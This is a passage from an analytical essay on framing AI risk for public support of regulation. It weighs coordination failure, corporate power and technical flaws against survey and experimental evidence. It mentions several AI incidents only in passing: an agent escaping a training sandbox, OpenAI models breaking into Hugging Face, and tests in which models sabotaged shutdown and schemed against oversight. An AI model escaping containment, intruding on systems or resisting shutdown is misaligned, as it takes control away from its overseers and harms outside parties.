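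OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from losing ground to reckless ones. The company says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", when an agent broke out of a training sandbox in September.

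That pause is useful evidence that caution can be expensive, though the company itself estimated the cost. The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a specified penalty, such an agreement could work in an assurance game but would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's plan comes closer to supplying a penalty because it would let a government block training.

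### Rules for everyone

The coordination argument supports several of the same rules as the technical-flaw argument, but for a different reason. The public can use a technical audit to learn whether a model is safe enough. In a race, developers can also use it to check that a competitor is complying with shared limits, which makes it less risky for them to comply too. The most important feature of any rule is therefore that it binds every developer capable of winning the race. If only the most conscientious company follows a strict standard, that company might simply fall behind.

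Verification is difficult because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors on the premises. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks have these supervisors because the government requires them. Evaluators whom a company invites might be badly paid compared with its staff and hope to join them, or might depend on the same funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before it collapsed. This is a strong objection to voluntary schemes. It applies less to Amodei's November proposal to write embedded evaluators into law,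 although much would depend on who appointed and paid them.

International coordination is harder. Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe write, legislatures, agencies and courts can change incentives for everybody, and the main obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of money and expertise. No such authority exists above states, so countries would need to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the lines, find technical means to monitor compliance, and have the political means to punish cheating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that governments have done this before, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

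Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start an AI agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and through cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, it could be an exaggeration to tell the public that both countries are trapped in a race.

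### Does this description excuse the companies?

A company has a reason to prefer an explanation of AI risk that blames no one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. In response, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors". David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

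Karpf's version is harder to dismiss because he accepts much of the argument. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits Anthropic already carries out, so the burden would fall on everyone else. Political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger raise a related objection about climate policy, blaming powerful interests more than the difficulty of cooperation.

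Defenders can reply that a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for this kind of law. Both laboratories in the example get 2 without the penalty and 3 with it, so each should want the penalty to apply to both. Amodei also warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

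A company seeking an advantage over its rivals would also ask for regulation, so the request alone is weak evidence of sincerity, and its details are more informative. A sincere company should accept a rule that burdens it as much as its rivals, with an enforcer it did not choose. By that standard, the case against Amodei is mixed. Required audits would add little burden for Anthropic if it already does them. A mandatory wait before a new model helps to build the next would presumably burden the company with the strongest model the most, although it might also help that company by slowing everyone behind it.

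Even a sincere company remains responsible for some of the pressure. Uber's engineers were under pressure too, and they still chose to switch off the brake. In the race model, with µ and *e* equal to 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a careful company can reduce the overall risk by influencing the others. The model leaves out that influence, so this result doesn't refute his argument, but it does mean that the burden of proof is on the company that joins.

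An advocate can therefore say both that competition makes restraint hard and that the companies chose to compete. This message may work better coming from someone other than a chief executive, since warnings from technology executives did not persuade conservatives in the Engagious dial tests. That result was about whether listeners believed in the danger, and Engagious did not test whether they would accept executives' explanations of competitive pressure.

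## The case for blaming concentrated power

People who blame concentrated power for AI risk say that attributing it to a technical flaw, or to a coordination failure that made companies hurry, leaves out who made the decisions, who stood to gain and who would bear the harm. In their view, executives chose to enter the race to build AI and investors funded it, while the public carries much of the risk without having had a say.

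People who blame concentrated power also think the public will demand a rule only once it can see who would have to obey it. Diffusion's 2026 report *What the UK public thinks about AI* warns campaigners that "without clear actors, responsibility dissolves". It tells them never to describe AI as the actor, because a person who hears that "AI is taking your job" has nobody to make demands of.

Diffusion bases this partly on focus groups with 48 people. Participants who talked about "the rich and powerful" tended to think that government action was possible and worth demanding, while those who talked about machines outrunning us tended to express dread and resignation. But one researcher did the coding, with an AI model as a cross-check, and more than half the participants expressed both attitudes. People who already believe in political action may also be quicker to name a culprit, in which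 case naming a culprit for everyone else might not change much.

### The argument from climate politics

Climate change is the standard example of a coordination problem. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to "free ride" by leaving the cuts to others. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018, journal version 2020) argues that the main obstacle to climate policy is conflict within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. For example, a coal mine owner has good reason to fight a carbon tax whatever other countries do.

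Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites for two patterns they thought free riding should produce. Governments should match each other's climate efforts, and they should do little until a treaty restrains free riders. The researchers found good evidence of neither pattern. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, with or without a treaty. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* warned diplomats that it is possible to hate cheaters too much.

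Some evidence fits either theory. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, which looks like fear of free riders. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, and companies that stood to lose from a treaty had reason to use both arguments.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action predict neither pattern, so failing to find them is not evidence for or against free riding. For example, suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of emissions cut is worth £1 to every one of them. Cutting *q* units costs a country £*q*²/2, so each further unit costs about £*q*. A country that considers only its own benefit stops at *q* = 1, when the next unit costs £1. If it counted all ten countries' benefits, it would continue to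 *q* = 10, when the next unit costs £10.

Each country therefore cuts one unit without a treaty, and does so however much the others cut. Aklin and Mildenberger observed both patterns, yet free riding explains why no country cuts the other nine units. The two AI laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma behave similarly. Each rushes no matter what its rival does, so an observer would see no matching there either.

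In their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain that the evidence for free riding is still missing. That is a fair challenge to a very influential theory, but a lack of evidence for free riding isn't evidence against it. A formal model by the political scientist Melnick suggests one reason free riding might be hard to see. When one country adopts a climate policy, others are tempted to free ride on it, but they may also take it as a sign that such policies are worthwhile. If the two effects roughly cancel out, governments will seem to ignore each other.

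The public seems to notice what other countries do. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries. Unconditional pledges by one government raised support for ambitious policy abroad, but promises to act only if others did had no such effect.

Kennard and Schnakenberg's objection doesn't undermine the claim that domestic groups who stand to lose from a policy can block it, even where nobody fears free riders. But the stronger claim, that free riding matters little, remains unproven, so a campaigner can't cite the criticized work to show that the AI race is an excuse.

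### When the companies ask for rules

The theory that policy is a fight between winners and losers seems to fit AI badly. If it were right, the companies that profit from unrestricted development would resist regulation, but several of the largest have asked for joint limits. The coordination argument easily explains these requests.

People who blame concentrated power can reply that the content of the rules matters. Amodei's five principles leave out liability and competition law, which would threaten the companies' profits and size more directly. There is also plenty of domestic conflict over AI. SpaceX was missing from the July statement, and a White House adviser attacked Amodei's plan. Contrary to a simple version of the theory, this conflict doesn't have all the companies on one side and the public on the other.

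The two explanations conflict most directly over competition law. Rival companies may need antitrust permission to slow down together, and to someone worried about corporate power, that permission looks like a licence for a cartel. The government could avoid this problem by setting the limits itself, so that the companies don't have to agree among themselves.

### What the UK survey asked

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), the full edition of the Diffusion report, contains the best-known evidence that this frame can unite opposing voters. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults online (2,774 after weighting) between 27 November and 19 December 2025, including extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in marginal seats. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, paid for the work. Stone, who runs Diffusion, says the foundation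 had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions.

Respondents chose between two statements. One called for reining in "the unchecked power of the billionaires and wealthy corporations" that use technologies like AI. In one version they did so to expand their fortunes at the expense of British jobs and wages, and in another to "take over and control too many aspects of our lives". The opposing statement called for supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists behind such technologies because they help the economy and national security. Overall, 63.5% chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1% chose to support business. The parties differed widely:

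| Intended vote | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |

Stone calls this the only frame tested that bridges the divide between the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. The lead among Reform voters is large enough to be convincing, but the majority is less certain. About 23% of the sample, or some 640 people, intended to vote Reform. If the survey's overall margin of error of 2.7 points grows in the usual way for a smaller group, it is about 5.6 points for Reform voters, so the true figure could be just under half.

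Stone describes no comparison group that answered a policy question without first reading about billionaires, so the survey can't show that the frame raised support for anything. Neither statement mentions regulation or catastrophic risk, and someone who wants to rein in billionaires might be thinking of taxes. A separate question did mention laws, and 85% wanted strong ones to make AI safe, which leaves little room for any frame to raise support.

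The survey did randomly assign the wording of one question. Three groups rated how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. One group saw no added wording, another saw "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third saw "before China does". The wording about the United States raised the share answering "very" or "extremely" important from 53% to 63%. The share rose from 37% to 57% among Green voters and from 53% to 57% among Reform voters, so the billionaire statement wasn't the only one to attract majorities in both parties. However, a chart with the same results describes the question as being about strong laws to regulate AI, so it is unclear what people were rating.

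Diffusion's publicity overstates its survey results. The website for its *UK AI Compass* says that 63.5% want to rein in "the US tech billionaires behind AI", but the survey statement didn't mention the United States. The website also gives Labour support as 73%, while the report gives 62%.

### Does naming a culprit persuade?

Diffusion also had respondents listen to five short messages in random order and rate how persuasive each was, from 0 to 100. The average ratings afterwards were:

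| Message | Whom it blames | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pay creators for work used to train AI | US technology firms led by billionaires | 75.4 |
| Give a regulator power to test and switch off unsafe systems | Large companies | 72.7 |
| Give workers a say in automation | Global corporations | 72.2 |
| Keep powerful AI under human control | Nobody | 70.4 |
| Support innovation with clear rules | Nobody | 67.1 |

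Stone concludes that messages work best when they name an actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. The ranking is consistent with that conclusion, but the five messages were on five different subjects, so we can't tell which of these elements mattered. People may simply care more about artists' pay than about losing control of AI. The regulator message, which is about faults in machines and is close to the technical-flaw frame, scored slightly higher than the workers message, an accusation that corporations pocket the profits.

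Only the message about human control is mainly about catastrophe, and nobody tested a version of it that named a culprit. Experiments with messages blaming fossil-fuel companies for climate change come closer to that test, though on a different subject.

### Rules that follow from blaming power

Liability law would make companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a shortcut saves a developer £20 million and adds a 1% chance of £5 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is £50 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would refuse the shortcut. But a company that goes bankrupt after paying £1 billion faces an expected bill of only £10 million, so the shortcut is profitable again. Liability therefore works least well for the largest disasters, unless the law also requires insurance or checks before release.

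Competition law could block mergers, stop companies from using their control of chips or cloud computing to exclude rivals, or break up the largest firms. These measures would reduce any one owner's power over the technology and politicians, but they wouldn't by themselves make a model safer.

Public oversight is closest to the remedies that follow from the other explanations. In the survey, 78% wanted the government to have the power to investigate, audit and if necessary halt risky systems, while 10% preferred to trust companies to manage safety voluntarily. For someone worried about concentrated power, the regulator's independence matters as much as its technical skill.

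### Parties, plots and good owners

Blaming concentrated power may divide people by party. The frame unites Greens with a majority or near-majority of Reform voters but splits Conservatives almost evenly, and naming particular billionaires could widen the divide. Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, has a favourable rating from 44% of Reform voters and 3% of Greens. People who agree on a culprit may also disagree about who should restrain the culprit. More in Common, a research group, reports that Reform supporters trust every kind of institution less than other voters do to handle new technology, and are especially wary of Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. A campaign could therefore persuade Reform supporters that billionaires are to blame without persuading them to support regulation by Ofcom.

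Talk of a takeover by billionaires can also suggest a secret plot, as can the "rigged system" messages tested by the FrameWorks Institute, a US research organisation. One retired man told Diffusion's researchers that "the 1% control the 99%" and spoke of "divide and conquer". Campaigners can instead point to decisions that companies have disclosed and say who made them, as Public Citizen did after the Hugging Face break-in. The more dramatic language may not help anyway. Among the most alarmed fifth of the public, 91% chose the statement about jobs and wages and 85% chose the one about taking over, although the takeover statement did better with some other groups.

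The most serious objection is that good owners can still build dangerous systems. AISI has no shareholders, yet a model it was testing affected outsiders. Defenders can answer that a public owner would have less reason to cut testing short and would have to explain itself to voters. Public ownership would probably reduce the risk, but it wouldn't give anyone a reliable way to predict what a model will do.

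Breaking up the companies could even increase the danger, because risk rises with the number of teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A government worried about both concentrated power and racing might do better to keep the number of developers the same and remove their owners' power to decide on dangerous releases.

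## Does the stated cause change support for regulation?

No known experiment randomly assigns people to read either a competition explanation or a technical explanation of AI risk and then asks whether they support regulation. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, varied the topic of a message (racial bias, automation at work or the social effects of language models) and who delivered it. Other researchers have compared benefits with risks, distant dangers with present ones, and early arrival dates with late ones. The closest test of causes is a set of experiments that included messages about bad data and messages about corporate power, but these concerned discrimination rather than catastrophe.

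### Bad data or a rigged system

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three online experiments with 7,867 American adults, which ran between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on their messages, names no funder. In each experiment a control group went straight to the questions, while everyone else first read a short message about AI. None of the messages mentioned developers racing one another, but some located the trouble in the data and others in the people in charge:

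| Message | Experiment | What goes wrong | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Garbage in = garbage out" | Second | Biased or incomplete data produce biased results | Stricter rules on training data |
| "Critique of status quo" | Second | Companies put profit first, face few rules and escape accountability | Action now, with no specific policy |
| "Rigged system", general | Third | The wealthy and powerful control AI and use it to keep their status | Holding them accountable and regulating data |
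| "Rigged system", corporations | Third | Big corporations control AI and ignore the harm | Holding corporations accountable and regulating data |

The "garbage in" message is close to the technical-flaw frame, and the other three are versions of the concentrated-power frame. The second experiment allows a randomised comparison of "garbage in" with "critique of status quo". The third allows a similar comparison between its messages about biased data and its two "rigged system" messages. Comparing "garbage in" with a "rigged system" message is less reliable, because they were tested in different experiments and public opinion about AI may have changed between them. One message in the third experiment mentions ChatGPT, so that experiment must have taken place after ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

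Even "garbage in" and "critique of status quo" differ in more than the stated cause. Only "garbage in" includes a specific demand. The critique includes complaints about low standards and irresponsible programming, which are partly technical problems. The general "rigged system" text is almost twice as long as "garbage in".

The questionnaire was well suited to the comparison. In the second experiment, people rated ten policies, including a right to sue companies, independent audits of training data and a new federal commission. They were told that some of the policies might raise taxes, and that possible cost should have left more room for a message to raise support. They also rated separately whether the government, corporations and society as a whole could reduce bias in AI. These answers could have shown campaigners whether blaming companies raises support for a law while lowering confidence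 that anyone will pass it.

The published appendix doesn't contain those answers. Its four charts all show beliefs about AI, such as whether it is unbiased, whether it causes harm and whether it can function without people. They have no bar for policy support or collective efficacy, and none for "critique of status quo" or either "rigged system" message. These messages may still have had an effect, because the appendix covers only data that support the FrameWorks Institute's recommendations. It also has no bar for an effect that the institute reports in its brief for campaigners, where an appeal to justice helped survey respondents see how biased AI harms people.

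One published study compared two messages about bias in AI. The first said that people build AI from the data of a biased society, so its results echo those biases. The second added that the powerful have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests. Compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.50% higher with the second message and 1.75% higher with the first. The 1.75% increase was not statistically significant.

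FrameWorks compared each version with the control group, not with the other version. The third experiment divided 3,379 people into 15 groups of about 225. Suppose the control group averaged 65 on the institute's 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20. The 6.50% effect would then be 4.2 points, and chance would produce an effect that large about one time in 40. The gap between the two versions would be 3.1 points, which chance would produce about one time in ten. On these assumptions, which are only a guess at the real spread of answers, the experiment doesn't establish that mentioning power helped.

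Some significant results could also be due to chance. If FrameWorks compared 14 messages with the control group on eight scales, it made 112 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five or six of these would be significant even if no message had any effect, and FrameWorks does not describe correcting for this.

The other charts show effects of similar size. Two versions of "garbage in" changed beliefs about bias and harm by between 3% and 7%, though some of these changes were only marginally significant. A metaphor comparing AI to an amplifier reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 3.99%. Messages about the people who design and run AI reduced the belief that it doesn't need humans by 4.42% and 6.23%. These are all changes in what people understand about AI, and someone who learns that an algorithm discriminates can still oppose a federal commission.

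FrameWorks nonetheless recommends presenting AI as an issue of social power. Part of its evidence comes from August 2024, when interviewers asked 50 people about AI, showed them messages and asked again. After reading about systems of power, people suggested remedies such as transparency about data and better regulation of the industry. The interviews had no control group, so the change could have come from a second chance to think about the subject. The messages also hinted at remedies, since one called for holding corporations accountable.

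The institute's explanation is still plausible, though no published measurement shows that explaining harm from AI as a "glitch" lowers support for a law. The institute found that people tend to blame such harm on whoever misuses the AI, and so underestimate the need to regulate the industry. It also argues that examples of injustice make harm harder to dismiss as a "glitch". A similar worry is that people who hear about a technical flaw will leave the company to fix it.

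*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulation was higher among people who thought AI was very risky and among people who knew more about it. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no significant difference. If anger at companies drove support for regulation, people who distrust technology firms should have been more supportive. But these are correlations, and they may hide an effect of distrust. The analysis estimated the influence of trust among people who perceived similar levels of risk, so if distrusting a company makes its products seem riskier, the estimate omits part of the effect of distrust.

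### A definition that calms people

FrameWorks advises campaigners to first define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI might one day "take over". The institute regards that as a good result because it wants people to think about discrimination in policing, health insurance and child welfare, and to see AI as something humans control.

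A campaigner worried about loss of control has more reason for caution, because the definition works by removing the fear that such a campaigner is trying to explain. It could still help, because people who believe humans are in charge of AI may also believe that a law could work. But people who are less afraid may see less need for the law. FrameWorks' first experiment included both the definitions and questions about policy and efficacy, but again the appendix does not chart those outcomes.

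The FrameWorks definition is also a poor description of what AI models do in 2026. Finding patterns in data is still a fair summary of how developers train them, but it wouldn't lead a reader to expect what the trained systems can do. In April 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. The institute also cites controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged instructions to shut down and schemed against oversight.

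The statement about consciousness is irrelevant to this kind of danger, since OpenAI's models didn't need to be aware of anything to break into Hugging Face. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition leaves out technical detail, and says campaigners can add complexity later. But the reassurance that humans control AI is more than a simplification, because people dispute whether humans can do so reliably.

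The institute also wants to calm people because, it argues, talk of a contest between humans and machines crowds out concern about how AI spreads human biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a similar idea in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

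The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, but there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Campaigners can therefore talk about catastrophe with little risk of distracting people from present harms such as discrimination, but most people probably won't rank catastrophe first.

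Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but their article is about distraction and doesn't report the effect on either. They also didn't vary the cause of the danger. Their two sets of warnings differed in what harm AI would do and when.

### Whether a warning raises support

People become somewhat more favourable to regulation after reading about AI's harms. In a randomised experiment with 3,165 Americans in May 2024, respondents read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, covering jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a brief definition of AI. The article on risks raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits didn't significantly reduce it.

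If answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the risk article's effect on support for regulation was 0.14 standard deviations, about the same as the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs. The article had a much larger effect on readers' pessimism about AI's impact on daily life, which rose by 0.80 points on the same kind of scale. Support for regulation may have risen less because many people already wanted it.

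A weakness in the design is that the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The other two groups may therefore have had a larger share of careful readers, who may think differently about regulation regardless of what they read.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a randomised experiment on 2,142 Americans and found that a positive message about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI and raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Campaigners for regulation might take this as a reason to answer optimistic claims, although the effect of an environmental message may have little bearing on support for rules against catastrophe.

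Telling people that the danger is close doesn't seem to increase their support for policy responses much. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, told three of them that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions starting in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the fourth no date. People's views on responses such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation hardly changed. Only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs, and Menon and Zhang suggest that the later date may have been more believable.

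With about 610 people in each group, this experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one. It also concerned jobs, and the forecasts are now more than two years old. Still, it is better evidence about deadlines than a campaigner's intuition that closer threats are more persuasive.

These experiments all vary whether AI seems harmful, or how soon, but not why. Describing the cause would probably have a smaller effect than a warning does, because both groups would read a warning and only the stated cause would differ. Even an effect of 0.14 takes about 800 people per group to detect, more than three times as many as FrameWorks had. The lack of published effects is therefore not a sign that the stated cause doesn't matter.

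### The choice voters are given

The poll that the AI Policy Institute conducted in June 2026 is sometimes a better guide to which question to ask than to which explanation to give. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online and published the results itself. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways:

| What voters were asked | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
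|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
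| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

The figures support the institute's conclusion that a majority for oversight survives changes in wording. But the questions propose different policies and compare them with different alternatives, so the 19-point gap between the top and bottom rows doesn't measure the effect of a frame. Almost any policy will look good next to no regulation, whereas some voters like the option of companies writing their own standards. None of the questions gives a reason why AI is dangerous.

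Two comparisons are a little more informative. A formal review drew 68% support when it was likened to the one for new drugs and 65% without that comparison. The difference is smaller than the survey's 4.2-point margin of error, so likening the review to drug approval may have added nothing. The questions also differed in form, since the first offered a choice between two approaches and the second asked only for support or opposition. The question about government-led and company-led standards comes closest to testing distrust of companies, and it produced one of the lower figures. Perhaps many people who want rules think companies understand the technology better than officials do.

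Support for banning a local data centre depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative included safety, transparency and job protections. Many voters presumably wanted safeguards and chose whichever answer came closest, so the difference may not reflect a change in their views about data centres.

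An advocate could easily mistake such a change for persuasion. If a campaign tests a coordination message with a question about an international treaty and a technical message with a question about safety testing, the technical message may get more support only because testing is more popular. In the same poll, 71% supported mandatory testing before release and 55% supported working with allies on standards.

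### Concrete examples and causes

Some evidence suggests that campaigners should focus less on the stated cause and more on giving people a concrete case. The best example comes from Engagious's focus groups. Liberals found executives' warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not, but the Hugging Face break-in then made catastrophe seem plausible. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in before, and many were horrified. The focus groups were not a randomised experiment, and Engagious names no client.

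This is useful evidence about what makes people believe in the danger. It is weaker evidence about what changes support for regulation. Participants in the first round already favoured all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", so the incident could not increase support much. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly in both rounds and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation".

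The order of Engagious's argument may also have mattered. Its script began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the break-in, and only then discussed catastrophe and the need for rules. CFG's *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* also recommends starting with harms close to people's lives, based on a message test with 1,063 respondents. The Engagious groups do not show whether the break-in would have been as persuasive at the start of the script.

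FrameWorks also recommends real examples, but these can draw attention away from catastrophic risk. In its focus groups, facilitators described how police use past arrest data to decide where to send patrols. Because police have historically patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, those places have more recorded arrests, so the system sends even more officers there. Participants stopped discussing AI as a threat to humanity and began discussing how to prevent this kind of harm. FrameWorks wanted that change, but a campaigner for rules on the most powerful models may want an example that keeps attention on loss of control.

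Vividness alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a national survey, people who read a sentence about AI's benefits were more supportive of AI than people who read one about its dangers. Pictures made no difference, even when they showed menacing AIs from films. Of Menon and Zhang's dates, the latest produced the most worry, though one might expect earlier dates to make the threat feel more real. The common factor may be whether people believe what they are told. An actual break-in is easier to believe than a film villain or a forecast that AI will be able to replace workers in many professions within two years. This is only an interpretation, since no experiment has compared a believable example with an equally vivid but less believable one.

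Hou and colleagues similarly conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. In their randomised experiment with 815 people, human or mechanical wording made little difference, but the 97 who read articles about severe dangers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe.

The second of those changes should concern anyone who describes AI risk as a technical flaw, because safety testing is usually the first remedy they propose. The researchers calculated that the answers were about 37 times more likely if confidence in testing had changed than if it hadn't. However, they compared the same people before and after reading, and asked different questions about testing each time. If the later questions were harder to agree with, confidence would have seemed to fall even without the articles.

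The same articles hardly changed how much responsibility people assigned to developers for harm caused by AI. When participants ranked the user, the developer and the system itself by responsibility, there was moderate evidence that the developer's rank did not change. So people can become more alarmed about AI without becoming more inclined to blame the companies. A campaigner who wants people to blame the companies will probably have to argue for that explicitly.

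A message should therefore include both a concrete example and a cause. The Engagious script described the break-in and then called for rules on the grounds that companies weren't taking safety seriously. This claim about the companies' conduct may have persuaded some of the people whom the incident had alarmed.

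## Does talk of a race build support for restraint or for winning?

A campaigner who blames AI risk on competition also has to say who is competing, and the answer may determine whether listeners want a rule that binds every competitor or just want their own side to win.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could do harm, as could the race itself. Such talk could encourage people to neglect safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Campaigners who describe AI risk as a coordination failure could then help cause that failure.

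Avoiding talk of a race also has a drawback, because someone who has never heard about the pressure from rivals may reasonably ask why a worried company doesn't just slow down.

### The race as an argument against rules

Opponents of regulation already invoke the race often. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That year Congress also considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The moratorium did not become law. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models and said that policy would decide a "global AI competition".

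Companies and investors have also taken the argument to voters. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, where OpenAI cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright limits on training data.

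Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, although the evidence is more circumstantial because the government debates policy in private. In 2023, Chinese regulators kept strict rules on what AI services could generate but dropped a draft requirement that every service get a license before launch.

He responds to the race-to-win frame by arguing that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he thinks it makes no sense to give up safety for a brief advantage. This argument is reasonable in a law journal, but it is risky in a campaign because a voter who learns that China has almost caught up could easily conclude that there is no time for safety tests.

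Other critics dispute that the two countries are in the same race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the race to AGI is really between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". Transformer points out that China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. These criticisms aren't fully independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 warning and the research behind Transformer's article. But if the critics are right, a campaigner could truthfully describe a race between American companies, which American law could largely control.

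Listeners may confuse the two races. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, advocates and the public in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. He found that companies consistently described AI as a race, while advocates often used the language of war without naming an enemy. Stone thinks the public then comes to see a foreign state as the enemy and wants a national champion to defeat it. That is plausible, but he classified what people said and did not test how anyone responded to it. Lobbyists favor the race-to-win frame, but that doesn't prove it works on voters either.

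### Three messages about an arms race

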